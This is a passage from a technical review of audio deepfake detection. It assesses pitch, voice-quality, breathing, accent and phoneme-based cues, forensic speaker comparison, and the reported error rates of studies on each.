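| 16 | 2 | 16% | 2 minutes |
| 36 | 3 | 7% | 4.5 minutes |

Names could improve these numbers. The 95% figure counts names, acronyms, interjections and transparent compounds like "racecar" as known words, and they make up nearly 6% of the words in films and television. If a generator handled all of them as badly as rare words, the number of badly handled words would roughly double, to a little over one per clip. But the test can't use some rare words, because they have no obstruent directly before a vowel or because the pitch tracker fails.

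Neural detectors need much less speech than the pitch cue. Two versions of *Fake-Mamba* (2025) had EERs of 9.4% and 9.8% on recordings shorter than three seconds. The pitch cue would need about 28 independent rare words, or three and a half minutes of speech, to match them.

### What one score would say

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single recording's score supports the recording being fake rather than real. It is the probability of the score if the recording is fake, divided by its probability if the recording is real. When the scores of fake and real recordings form bell curves of equal width, van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages d² ÷ 2 for fake recordings and −d² ÷ 2 for real ones.

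For a single rare word with d = 0.5, a typical fake would have a likelihood ratio of e^0.125, or 1.13, so the examiner should multiply the odds that the recording is fake by 1.13. The typical ratio is 7.4 for 16 such words and 90 for 36.

The examiner has to combine these ratios with how common fakes are. If one recording in 100 is fake, a typical fake would get a 1.1% probability of being fake with one usable rare word, 7% with 16 words and 48% with 36. Even four and a half minutes of ideal data would leave the examiner undecided about a typical fake.

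*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) points out that a user's error rate depends on this prior probability as well as on the EER. With well-calibrated likelihood ratios, the error rate can't exceed the share of fakes, because calling every recording real would give an error rate equal to that share. If 1% of recordings are fake and both kinds of error are equally bad, a detector that has only one rare word per clip to go on should call practically everything real, which would make it right about 99% of the time but catch almost no fakes.

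### Why real recordings would be harder

The illustration assumes that words vary independently, but words in the same recording share a speaker, a mood and often a sentence. If the speaker is excited, pitch is higher in all of them, and averaging doesn't remove a shift that they all share. When every pair of words has a correlation of r, n words are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

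If the correlation between words in a clip is 0.1, 16 words carry as much information as 6.4 independent ones, and the EER rises from 16% to 26%. For 36 words, it rises from 7% to 24%. However long the recording, the effective number of words stays below ten and the EER stays above 21%.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the pitch after "m" and "n" in the same recording, would remove a general shift in pitch, but the baseline also varies randomly. If eight of the 16 rare words supply the baseline and the other eight begin with voiceless obstruents, d falls from 2 to 1 and the EER is 31%, even if the words are otherwise independent. The detector could use frequent words for the baseline instead, but these differ from rare words in length and emphasis, which also affect pitch.

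People also differ in how strongly consonants affect their pitch. A speaker with a naturally small effect would look synthetic in every rare word, and a longer recording would only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. Avoiding this mistake would require measuring the effect in that person's genuine speech. Yang and colleagues had about 20 minutes of genuine speech per public figure to estimate pitch range and average pitch. A detector given one clip from an unknown speaker has about 20 vowels, which may themselves be synthetic.

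Pitch-tracking errors raise the EER further. If the tracker failed on a tenth of the vowels, as it did in the first experiment, the EER for 16 words would rise only from 16% to 17%. Wrong f0 values are more damaging. Trackers sometimes mistake two vocal-fold cycles for one, which halves the measured f0. For a voice at 200 Hz, the error is 100 Hz, several times the size of the consonant effect. If such errors doubled the variance of the measurements, the EER for 16 words would rise to 24%.

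Published detectors that use pitch usually summarise it over the whole recording. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) found raw f0 contours ineffective as input to one of its classifiers, so that classifier uses ten summary values per recording. It targets abrupt jumps and flattened pitch, not consonant effects. A brief rise in one or two rare words would barely change most such summaries, so a detector for this cue would have to measure individual vowels.

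### An experiment that would test the cue

Researchers could record 200 people reading a script with many rare and invented words. The script would contain similar words that begin with different types of consonant: voiceless obstruents, voiced obstruents and nasals. Several generators would then produce the same sentences in the same voices. The researchers should also add the same noise and compression to the real and synthetic recordings.

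The generators should include at least one voice converter, as well as TTS systems with public training data, so that the researchers know which words each TTS system was trained on. They would choose the pitch tracker, the baseline and the decision threshold using half of the speakers and some of the generators, then test the detector once on the remaining speakers and generators. If each of the 100 remaining speakers contributed one real and one fake recording, an error rate near 16% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

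The most informative result would be the error rate at different lengths, from five seconds to five minutes. Other speech studies already report results by length. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer's speaker-recognition system had EERs from 2.9% to 26% across combinations of recording lengths, which ranged from five seconds to one side of a whole phone call. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that detection generally improves with longer recordings, and in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026), nine detectors became notably worse as clips shrank from two seconds to half a second.

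For the pitch cue, d should double when the amount of speech quadruples, if the words are independent. If the error rate levels off early, correlated words or differences between speakers are limiting the detector, and longer recordings won't help. The researchers should also run the same detector on frequent words from the generators' training data. If it separates real from fake equally well there, it is relying on something other than a missing consonant effect in unfamiliar words.

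## Detectors built on measured pitch and voice quality

Detectors can also use measurements coarser than the pitch of single vowels, such as the average pitch of a voice and the regularity of its vibration. Studies of these detectors report error rates, unlike the study of consonants and vowel pitch. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) trained a network on six such measurements. Its EER was 4.0% on its training recordings and 24.7% on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that measure breathing or regional accent have had much lower error rates, but only with long recordings or many recordings of each voice.

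### Jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio

To measure jitter and shimmer, software marks every cycle of the vocal folds in a stretch of voiced speech. If T is the length of a cycle and A its amplitude, the usual definitions are:

jitter = average difference in T between neighbouring cycles ÷ average T × 100%

shimmer = average difference in A between neighbouring cycles ÷ average A × 100%

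The differences count as positive whether a cycle is longer or shorter than the one before. Suppose four cycles last 8.00, 8.08, 7.96 and 8.04 ms, an f0 of about 125 Hz. Neighbouring cycles differ by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08 ms, or 0.093 ms on average. The average cycle lasts 8.02 ms, so jitter is 0.093 ÷ 8.02, or about 1.2%.

The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the part of the sound that repeats from cycle to cycle with the part that doesn't:

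HNR = 10 × log₁₀(periodic energy ÷ noise energy)

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) is 20 decibels (dB) if 99% of the energy is periodic, and 9.5 dB if 90% is.

Jitter barely reflects intonation. If the cycles shorten from 8 ms to 7 ms in 50 equal steps, pitch rises by more than two semitones, but jitter is only about 0.3%.

Jitter is also hard to measure. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, samples are 0.0625 ms apart, so the average difference in the example is one and a half samples. The software has to estimate where each cycle begins to within a fraction of a sample, and a little noise can shift that estimate.

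### Earlier detectors based on pitch

*Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023), a survey, describes several earlier attempts to use f0. De Leon and colleagues used statistics of the pitch pattern, including the stability of the average pitch. Others combined frame-by-frame changes in pitch with spectral features. According to the survey, pitch patterns are more useful against TTS than against voice conversion, which usually copies a human speaker's f0. They are especially useful against unit selection, an older method that joins fragments of recorded speech and can leave jumps in pitch at the joins.

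Xue, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Based on a Combination of F0 Information and Real*, thought synthetic f0 was "still too average" but found its distribution too irregular to use directly, so they gave a neural network the part of the spectrogram below 400 Hz, where most f0 values lie. On ASVspoof 2019, the EER was 1.2% with this band, 4.8% with the whole spectrogram and 11.5% with everything above 400 Hz. Adding two other spectral representations that contain phase information to the low band reduced the EER to 0.4%.

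The test included 11 generation methods that were absent from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised particular generators. But besides f0, the band below 400 Hz contains the lower harmonics of a deep voice, the first formant of "ee" and low background noise. It would also show the long silences at the start of the real recordings. The result therefore doesn't establish that pitch itself separates real from fake speech, and Xue and colleagues tested the method on only one dataset.

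### Six measurements and a recurrent network

Clinicians use jitter, shimmer and HNR to examine disordered voices. Warren and colleagues proposed treating deepfakes as if they were a speech disorder. Their six measurements are jitter, shimmer, and the means and standard deviations of f0 and HNR.

They took the measurements with Praat, a standard program for phonetic analysis. Its default settings assume a human speaker, so it may discard pitch values that a larynx could not produce, although these could reveal a fake. The researchers therefore searched for better values of four settings:

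- the level below which Praat treats the signal as silence
- its preference for higher pitch candidates
- its penalty for large jumps in pitch
- its penalty for switching between voiced and voiceless sound.

They trained 2,200 networks with different settings and chose the settings with the lowest EER. This makes sense for detection, but the resulting jitter values are not comparable with clinical ones. The settings are also tuned to the fakes in this dataset and may not work as well on others.

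The final detector is a recurrent network, which processes the measurements window by window and carries information forward from earlier windows. Windows without voicing get zero for every measurement, and shorter recordings get extra zeros at the end. These zeros also give the network information about when a speaker pauses and how long the recording lasts. Some of the detector's success could therefore come from differences in silence between real and fake files, a known problem in the ASVspoof datasets.

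The training and validation recordings come from the same 20 speakers. The evaluation recordings come from more sources and over 100 generation algorithms, and they went through lossy compression. The equal error rate (EER) rose from 3.99% in training to 10.48% in validation and 24.72% in evaluation. The validation figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers used that set to choose among five network designs.

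They also reran four baseline detectors that the organisers of ASVspoof 2021 provided. The table shows the results on the evaluation recordings, with a rule that labels every recording "fake" for comparison.

| Detector | EER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six pitch and voice measurements | 24.7% | 93% |
| Baseline 1 (statistical model of the spectrum) | 25.5% | 47% |
| Baseline 2 (statistical model of the spectrum) | 25.4% | 46% |
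| Baseline 3 (convolutional network) | 22.9% | 93% |
| Baseline 4 (RawNet2) | 22.1% | 95% |
| Always answering "fake" | 50% | 96.3% |

The detector's EER is about the same as the baselines', which is notable because it uses only six measurements. But the baselines were weak even in 2021, and an EER near 25% is too high for judging single recordings.

### Why 93% accuracy is a poor result

The evaluation set contains 589,212 fake and 22,617 real recordings. Labeling every recording "fake" would be correct 96.3% of the time, which is better than the detector's 93%.

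The other reported figures show what kind of mistakes it makes. Its recall, the share of a class that it recognises, is 0.66. Its precision, the share of its answers for a class that are correct, is 0.61. With an accuracy of 93%, these values fit together only if both are averages over the real and fake classes. If 0.66 were the recall for fakes alone, the accuracy would be below 70%, and if it were the recall for real recordings alone, the precision would be about 0.30. The recall is therefore the average of the share of fakes that the detector labels fake (F) and the share of real recordings that it labels real (R):

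(F + R) ÷ 2 = 0.66

0.963 × F + 0.037 × R = 0.93

The solution is F ≈ 0.95 and R ≈ 0.37, which means the detector caught about 95% of the fakes but labelled nearly two-thirds of the real recordings as fake.

By the same calculation, the first baseline correctly identifies about 45% of fakes and 91% of real recordings. Its EER is nearly the same as the six-measurement detector's, so its accuracy of 47% mainly reflects a threshold biased towards "real". In a set with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, both detectors would be right about two-thirds of the time at these thresholds.

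### Whether synthetic voices are too smooth

To find out what the network relied on, Warren and colleagues retrained it with an attention layer, which gives more weight to some moments in a recording than to others. At the most influential moment, real speech had lower jitter and shimmer than fakes and a higher mean f0. The researchers conclude that these three measurements influenced the decision most.

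Because the attention layer selects moments rather than measurements, retraining the network with one measurement removed at a time would better test which ones matter. The difference in mean f0 may also have little to do with synthesis, since a larger share of women among the real recordings would be enough to produce it.

Higher jitter in fakes conflicts with the common view that synthetic voices are too regular. Ahmad, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) found support for that view in *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset*. In about 31,000 two-second clips, real speech had more varied pitch. Jitter also differed, which they interpret as a sign that synthetic voices are often too "perfect". Shimmer did not differ between real and synthetic speech (p ≈ 0.91).

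Part of the disagreement arises because "smooth" can refer to different timescales. A voice can have flat intonation over a sentence and still jump abruptly from one sound to the next. The 2023 survey describes transitions between sounds as smoother in human speech than in synthetic speech. Similarly, Nallaguntla and colleagues found that f0 changed more abruptly in angry speech from two voice converters than in real angry speech. Both observations are consistent with the finding that synthetic intonation is flatter over longer stretches.

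The results on jitter conflict, perhaps because recording noise raises measured jitter. Many of the real recordings in the ASVspoof datasets come from a studio, where low noise would make voices seem regular. Ahmad and colleagues attribute part of the high-frequency energy in the Fake-or-Real dataset's real speech to microphone noise, which would make those voices seem irregular. If noise does explain the conflict, measured jitter would depend more on the recording than on the speaker's larynx.

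Their best classifier had an EER of 7.3%, and 6.6% on clips played in a room and re-recorded. It used about 30 measurements, including several of the spectrum, so these error rates don't reflect pitch and voice quality alone. Simple linear classifiers using the same measurements had EERs of about 25%. The test speakers were new, but their recordings came from the same dataset, and the researchers left tests on other datasets for later.

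Some human voices have anomalies in pitch, but according to *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026), detectors based on jitter and shimmer rely on the assumption that these anomalies occur only in artificial speech. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could mistake people with monotone voices or speech disorders for fakes. A hoarse voice has high jitter, so a detector that learned to associate jitter with synthesis would be especially likely to label it synthetic.

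### How much evidence pitch adds

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* measures the contribution of pitch separately. The system has five small classifiers, called experts, each of which checks for one known flaw in synthetic speech. The pitch expert checks for flattened pitch and abrupt jumps in pitch.

The expert is trained on pitch tracks from real recordings and altered copies of those tracks, never on synthetic speech. To make some of the copies, the researchers cut each track into pieces of 80 to 160 ms, raised or lowered some of them by 8% to 30%, and shuffled some of these. In other copies, they pulled the whole track toward its median. The originals and copies differ only in pitch, so the expert can't learn to rely on differences in microphones or silence.

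The pitch expert had an EER of 29.4% on speech from a unit selection system, which should contain such jumps. The other four experts had EERs between 6.2% and 23.0% on systems chosen to suit them.

The researchers then converted the scores into log-likelihood ratios, so that zero means no evidence either way. The pitch expert averaged between −0.02 and 0.03 for each of the ten TTS systems in ASVspoof 2019. A value of 0.03 multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by only 1.03. The expert for unnatural changes in loudness averaged 2.09 for one system, which multiplies the odds by about 8.

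The pitch expert also failed on newer fakes. Its average was within 0.02 of zero for every system in two later datasets, ASVspoof 5 and SpoofCeleb. The researchers had not used fakes from either dataset to set up the experts, so this was a test on unseen generators.

The unit selection system scored −0.02 in ASVspoof 2019, slightly lower than real speech, even though the expert could partly recognise it before the conversion. The conversion used three synthesis systems together. If the other two had fewer pitch jumps than human speech, they would have cancelled out the evidence from unit selection. A pitch detector that has to catch fakes with more jumps and fakes with fewer can't simply treat more irregularity as a sign of synthesis.

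Together, the five experts had an EER of 19.8% on ASVspoof 2019. When the researchers added a sixth that measured only the duration of silences, the EER fell to about 12%. They included it to show how their method can expose a shortcut.

### Resistance to deliberate changes

Warren and colleagues argue that a detector based on pitch and voice quality is harder to fool than one that processes the waveform directly. They altered 2,800 recordings very slightly to make RawNet2, the best of the four baselines, misclassify them. RawNet2's accuracy fell below 1%, while their own detector's accuracy hardly changed.

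But the changes were designed to deceive RawNet2, so the test doesn't show how the pitch detector would handle changes designed against it. The researchers say the usual method of designing such changes can't be applied to their detector, because it requires a gradient, which shows how each small change in the audio affects the score, and Praat's pitch tracker doesn't provide one. Other attacks need no gradient, however, and a forger could also change the pitch or regularity of the synthetic voice itself.

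### Breathing

People have to breathe when they talk, while a TTS system only produces breaths if it has learned to. Layton, De Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Every Breath You Don't Take*, built a detector on this difference. They trained a network to find breaths in about five hours of podcasts by four speakers. For each new recording, they calculated the number of breaths per minute, their average length and the average time between them.

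They tested the method on audio versions of news articles. Two outlets supplied 277 articles read by TTS, and two supplied 56 read by people. No outlet appeared in both the training and the test data. A simple classifier labelled all 205 synthetic and 27 human test articles correctly, for an EER of 0%.

The test uses unseen outlets, but it is small. There are only two outlets of each kind, so it compares one TTS outlet with one outlet that uses human readers. If the readers at that second outlet all breathe audibly, 27 correct answers are weak evidence about other readers. The same classifier labelled five of 29 human articles in the training data as fake, which suggests that outlets differ.

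A neural detector based on XLS-R and trained on ASVspoof data did much worse on the same articles, labelling 24 of the 27 human articles as fake. After the researchers added the training articles to its training data and retrained it, it classified all of those articles correctly but labelled every test article as human. It had apparently learned to recognise the outlets, whereas the breath measurements also worked on new outlets.

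Breath detection needs long recordings. Layton and colleagues expect 8 to 14 breaths per minute, so clips of 4.3 seconds, the average length in In-the-Wild, would average at most one breath each. The human news articles lasted about 27 minutes each. The researchers rejected ASVspoof 2021 as a test partly because 93% of its clips are shorter than five seconds.

This difference in breathing is also easy to remove. The researchers expect their detector to become less accurate if synthetic speech includes more frequent breaths, and they propose checking whether the breaths come at suitable points in the sentence. They also cite a study of ASVspoof 2019 in which voice conversion seemed to preserve breathing patterns that TTS systems failed to generate.

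Some newer fakes contain breaths, but of poor quality. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), natural breaths often pushed neural detectors toward "real", and abrupt or distorted ones pushed them toward "fake". More recent designs therefore use breathing as one cue among several. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) combines breathing with f0, jitter, shimmer and pauses in a simple classifier. *BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses breathing sounds to amplify parts of a self-supervised model's features.

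### Regional accents

Commercial TTS systems learn from speakers of many regions and may mix their accents. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (Leite, Valadares and Biscainho, 2026) tested whether this mixing can be used to detect synthetic speech. The study compared 364 human speakers from nine collections with 57 synthetic voices from eight providers, including OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs.

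They measured sounds that vary by region, such as an "s" at the end of a syllable, which sounds like "sh" in some accents. They used software that recognises individual speech sounds to estimate which variant a speaker had produced, and measured the formants of seven vowels. They then combined up to 50 recordings of each voice into one profile, because an accent is a trait of the speaker rather than of a single clip.

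To measure consistency within a recording, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of each variant. H is 0 if a speaker pronounces three such sounds as "s", "s" and "s", and 0.92 if the speaker pronounces them as "s", "s" and "sh". Synthetic voices switched much more often than human ones between variants of "r" at the end of a syllable (Cliff's delta 0.83) and of "t" and "d" (0.87). The difference for "s" was not significant.

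The table gives the lowest EERs for accent measurements alone, neural features alone, and the two combined. The neural features come from the same accent-related moments in the speech.

| Test | Accent only | Neural only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own collection, unseen TTS system | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| BRSpeech-DF, cloned voices | 37.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| FakeBrAccent, cloned voices, unseen speakers | 15.1% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
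| Unseen TTS source and unseen human corpus | 8.1% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The last test used a group of synthetic voices and a collection of human speech that were both new to the classifier. Accent measurements alone did about as well in this test as the best neural features.

The cue is much weaker for cloned voices. Leite and colleagues suggest that a clone can reproduce the accent of the person it imitates, while a provider's standard voice has no specific person to imitate. The cue is therefore less useful against impersonation, which uses cloned voices. A single clip is also too short. Accuracy was stable with up to ten recordings per voice and improved steadily only with more.

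Researchers need to know which sounds vary by region before they can apply the method to another language. The paper on neural encoding detection similarly notes that nasal vowels are normal in French but could look like an anomaly in another language.

### Sound durations and pronunciation

In *Detection of Cross-Dataset Fake Audio Based on Prosodic and Pronunciation Features*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) expected the length of a given speech sound to vary more in real speech than in fake speech. They had no transcripts, so they used the self-supervised model HuBERT to assign each short frame of audio to one of 100 sound categories. The number of consecutive frames in the same category indicates how long a sound lasts. They also took pronunciation features from a network trained to recognise English phonemes, and general speech features from a version of wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised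 model.

Every detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on that dataset and four others. VCC2020 contains only voice conversion, and ADD2022 contains Chinese recordings that are partly fake. The table shows the equal error rates (EERs).

| Features | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2015 | VCC2020 | In-the-Wild | ADD2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 66.5% | 48.5% |
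| Pronunciation | 11.8% | 25.3% | 40.8% | 58.5% | 45.4% |
| wav2vec | 3.2% | 6.6% | 19.3% | 43.8% | 35.2% |
| All three | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |

Duration alone was close to chance on VCC2020 and ADD2022, and worse than chance on In-the-Wild. Silence may partly explain the In-the-Wild result, because HuBERT's categories also cover silent frames, and the difference in silence between real and fake clips is reversed in that dataset. Silence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Elabid and Arar's silence-only classifier had an EER of no more than 58% there.

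Adding duration and pronunciation to wav2vec lowered the EER on all five datasets, so they seem to provide some information that the detector did not get from wav2vec alone. But the EER on In-the-Wild only fell from 43.8% to 36.8%. Combei and colleagues reached 3.4% on it with the same training dataset, a larger self-supervised model and no separate measurements of speech.

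## Comparing a suspect recording with one known speaker

Most detectors judge a recording without knowing whose voice it is meant to be. In a fraud or criminal case, investigators often know, and they may have genuine recordings of that person. They can then check whether the suspect recording matches how that person speaks, rather than whether it sounds synthetic in general. In a study of six speakers, the formants of a single vowel separated real speech from clones far better than long-term pitch did. But the same formants also partly separated two genuine sessions by the same person, so synthesis may explain only part of the difference between the real and cloned speech.

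A personal comparison is also fairer to hoarse or monotone speakers, because it uses their own voices as the standard.

### A familiar voice from an unknown source

Forensic voice examiners traditionally consider whether the known person or someone else spoke in a recording. Voice cloning adds a third possibility, that a machine imitated the known person. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that a close match therefore no longer establishes that the person spoke. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes write in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that examiners now face a different question, whether the known speaker or a deepfake system produced the recording.

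Ordinary speaker-comparison software measures how closely a recording resembles a known speaker, not whether it is synthetic. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, had an examiner run such software on recordings of four Czech public figures. The software reports a likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the recording fits the known speaker better than a different speaker. Genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Clones from YourTTS, a system from 2022, all scored below 1. But clones made with ElevenLabs in 2024 scored 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7. Three of the four therefore counted as evidence for the known speaker, and the examiner did not flag two of them as possibly synthetic.

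*Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) proposed an early approach to detecting fakes of a particular person. It compares a suspect recording with genuine ones and treats it as fake if the voices are not similar enough. The approach needs no examples of synthetic speech, so it isn't tied to particular generators. But it works only if a clone resembles the person less than the person's own recordings resemble one another. If the clone's overall voice matches, investigators have to look for differences in specific details.

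### Likelihood ratios and their cost

To judge whether a vowel is real or cloned, an examiner can use a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the vowel's measurement in the speaker's real speech divided by its probability in clones of that speaker. An LR of 3 supports real speech as strongly as an LR of 1/3 supports a clone.

Researchers often evaluate such ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

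Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over real samples + average of log₂(1 + LR) over cloned samples)

Suppose two real vowels both have an LR of 3, and two cloned vowels have LRs of 1/3 and 3. Each real vowel gets a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/3), or 0.42. The first cloned vowel gets the same penalty, but the second gets log₂(4), or 2, because its ratio wrongly supports real speech. The average penalty is 0.42 for the real vowels and 1.21 for the cloned ones, and Cllr is the mean of these two averages, 0.81. If the misleading ratio were 63 instead of 3, that vowel's penalty would be 6 and Cllr would be 1.81.

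A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and a system that always gives an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1. A value above 1 means the ratios do more harm than good. The EER reflects only whether real samples score higher than fakes, whereas Cllr also penalises ratios that overstate the evidence. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications and found no clear standard for a good value. In speaker recognition alone, Cllr ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, depending heavily on the dataset. Cllr is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same recordings.

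### Six speakers and their clones

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, applied this approach to three women and three men. *Forensic Science International* published the study in January 2026. Four speakers were Americans in YouTube interviews, whom the researchers identify only by initials. The other two were readers from the public speech collections LJ Speech and M-AILABS. The researchers cloned every voice with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and generated more than 250 sentences per speaker.

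They compared four kinds of measurement:

- the first three formants at the midpoint of one particular vowel
- long-term formants, which pool the values from all vowels
- long-term pitch, which pools all f0 values
- mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the spectrum of each 20 ms frame regardless of the sound being spoken.

Each combination of speaker and measurement had two statistical models, one fitted to real speech and the other to cloned speech. Each model was a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves that can describe a distribution with more than one peak. The likelihood ratio (LR) was the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

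The vowel in "book" gave the best results. The table shows EERs for five of the speakers.

| Speaker | "Book" vowel, real or clone | "Book" vowel, session 1 or 2 | Long-term pitch, real or clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JA (YouTube) | 5.8% | 16.8% | 38.1% |
| AM (YouTube) | 4.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% |
| NH (YouTube) | 7.5% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| LJ Speech | 11.1% | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| M-AILABS | 15.1% | 23.1% | 42.1% |

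For AM, Cllr was 0.21 with the vowel and 0.91 with long-term pitch, which is barely better than always giving an LR of 1. The other pooled measurements were also weak. Across AM, NH and the two readers, EERs were 22% to 38% for long-term formants and 31% to 37% for MFCCs.

An EER of 4.4% is low for a method that scores one vowel at a time, and a recording with several such vowels could provide more evidence. But the vowel occurs in relatively few common words, such as "could", "good" and "look", so a short clip may not contain it. The second-best vowel did much worse, with an EER of 17% for AM and NH, 20% for the M-AILABS reader and 28% for the LJ Speech reader. Choosing the best vowels after seeing the results also makes the error rates somewhat optimistic.

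### Two sessions by the same person

As a control, Yang and colleagues divided each person's genuine speech into two sessions and tested whether the same measurements could tell the sessions apart. For every speaker in the table, the clones were easier to distinguish from real speech than the second session was from the first. Accurate clones should have been harder to distinguish, because they were made from the first session, so the result suggests that the generators got something wrong.

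The EER between JA's two genuine sessions was 16.8%, whereas it would have been close to 50% if the sessions had been alike. If the measurements follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between the sessions, compared with 3.1 between real and cloned speech. By this measure, two genuine recordings of JA differed more than half as much as a recording and a clone. Subtracting one gap from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of synthesis, because the clone and the second session may differ from the first session in different ways.

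Years passed between some of the interviews, and the microphones, rooms and topics changed. Voices also change. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites research showing that Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted substantially in her Christmas broadcasts between the 1950s and the early 1970s. An examiner who compared a genuine broadcast from 1972 with recordings from 1955 could mistake this shift for a cloning error.

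Age and equipment are less convincing explanations for the LJ Speech reader, whose sessions were similar. Her long-term formants and pitch barely separated the sessions, with EERs of 42% and 46%, but the "book" vowel separated them better, with an EER of 22%. Different words might explain this, because the consonants around a vowel affect its formants. A session with many instances of "could" may therefore differ from one with many of "look". A flexible model fitted to only a few vowels can also pick up chance differences.

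For AM, NH and both readers, the "book" vowel was also the best vowel for telling the two sessions apart. It may therefore be unusually sensitive to any difference between two sets of recordings, rather than especially hard to clone. Generating the same sentences that the real speaker says would remove the differences in wording. Researchers could then test whether the method accepts genuine speech from a previously unseen session, as an examiner would need it to.

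### Recording quality and unknown generators

The YouTube recordings contain background noise and other imperfections, while the clones come straight from the generator. Because noise affects formant measurements, the models could partly be separating noisy from clean audio. The results for the two readers, whose real recordings were also clean, fit this explanation. Their EERs for the "book" vowel were 11% and 15%, compared with 4% to 8% for the three YouTube speakers in the table. Yang and colleagues also think that clean recordings make detection harder. With so few speakers, though, the difference could reflect individual voices or the difference between reading and conversation.

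A forger could reduce any difference in noise by adding noise to the clone or playing it over a phone line. Compression also affects formants, which raises a similar problem.

The method also needs examples of cloned speech from the generator a forger used, and an investigator usually doesn't know which one that was. The researchers modelled the output of two services they had chosen themselves. A different generator might make the same person's "book" vowel too high instead of too low, or get it right. An investigator could clone the person with several systems and model each one, but would still have no model for a system outside that set.

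### Why averages hide cloning errors

For AM, long-term pitch distinguished real speech from clones with an EER of 36.1%, and one genuine session from the other with an EER of 36.9%. For the M-AILABS reader, the values were 42.1% and 42.5%. By this measure, a clone's pitch differed from the speaker's real pitch about as much as the speaker's own pitch differed between sessions.

These values seem to describe single pitch measurements. Combining many measurements would not solve the problem, because it would also make the two genuine sessions easier to tell apart.

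A person's pitch varies with stress, fatigue, background noise and who they are talking to. Examiners have to allow for this variation, so a clone's pitch doesn't have to match the known speaker's exactly. In the study by Malinka and colleagues, one clone had an average f0 of about 114 Hz, roughly four and a half semitones above the genuine reference at 88 Hz. The speaker-comparison software still gave the clone an LR of 32.7 in favour of the known speaker.

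Pooling can also hide errors that go in opposite directions. If a clone's second formant is 100 Hz too high in one vowel and 100 Hz too low in another equally common vowel, the average is correct. Similarly, clones of the LJ Speech reader matched her long-term formants almost perfectly, but their second formant in "ah" was too low, as if the tongue were too far back.

Yang and colleagues suspect that generators miss details of accent and anatomy. Many Californians, for instance, pronounce the vowel in "dude" with the tongue further forward than other Americans do. If generators drift toward an average speaker, a clone should be least accurate in the vowels that the target speaker pronounces most differently from other people. Researchers could test this by first measuring those differences, then using them to predict which vowels the generator will get wrong.

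### Profiles built from individual sounds

Other methods build a profile of a person's sounds using only genuine recordings. In *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025) built each speaker's profile from 100 genuine clips. One version of the self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0 identified the phonemes in each clip, and another represented every instance of a phoneme as a list of 768 numbers. The profile stores all these lists, sorted by phoneme.

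To test a recording, the system compares each of its phonemes with all instances of the same phoneme in the profile. It calculates the cosine distance, which depends on the angle θ between two lists of numbers:

distance = 1 − cos θ

The system keeps only the smallest distance for each phoneme and averages these over the recording. In a simplified example with two numbers per sound, a profile contains two instances of "ee", (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A test sound at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 from the first and 0.04 from the second, so its score is 0.04. A real speaker can therefore pronounce a vowel in several ways and still get a low score, as long as the profile includes a similar example.

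The researchers compared this method with one that averages the same wav2vec features over the whole clip. The table shows the EERs.

| Dataset | Phoneme profile | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 27.5% | 30.9% |
| Purdue (clones from five systems) | 17.6% | 26.5% |
| TIMIT-TTS | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 25.8% | 6.8% |

The phoneme profile performed better than the whole-clip method on two datasets and worse on two. The ASVspoof 2019 recordings often contained less than a second of usable phonemes. The whole-clip method may also have benefited from that dataset's differences in silence, which the phoneme method discards.

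An EER of 27.5% on In-the-Wild is poor compared with the best general detectors, which are below 2%, but those were trained on large collections of fakes and this method used none. Moderate noise also affected this method less than the whole-clip method, although the strongest noise tested raised its EER on In-the-Wild by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the whole-clip method.

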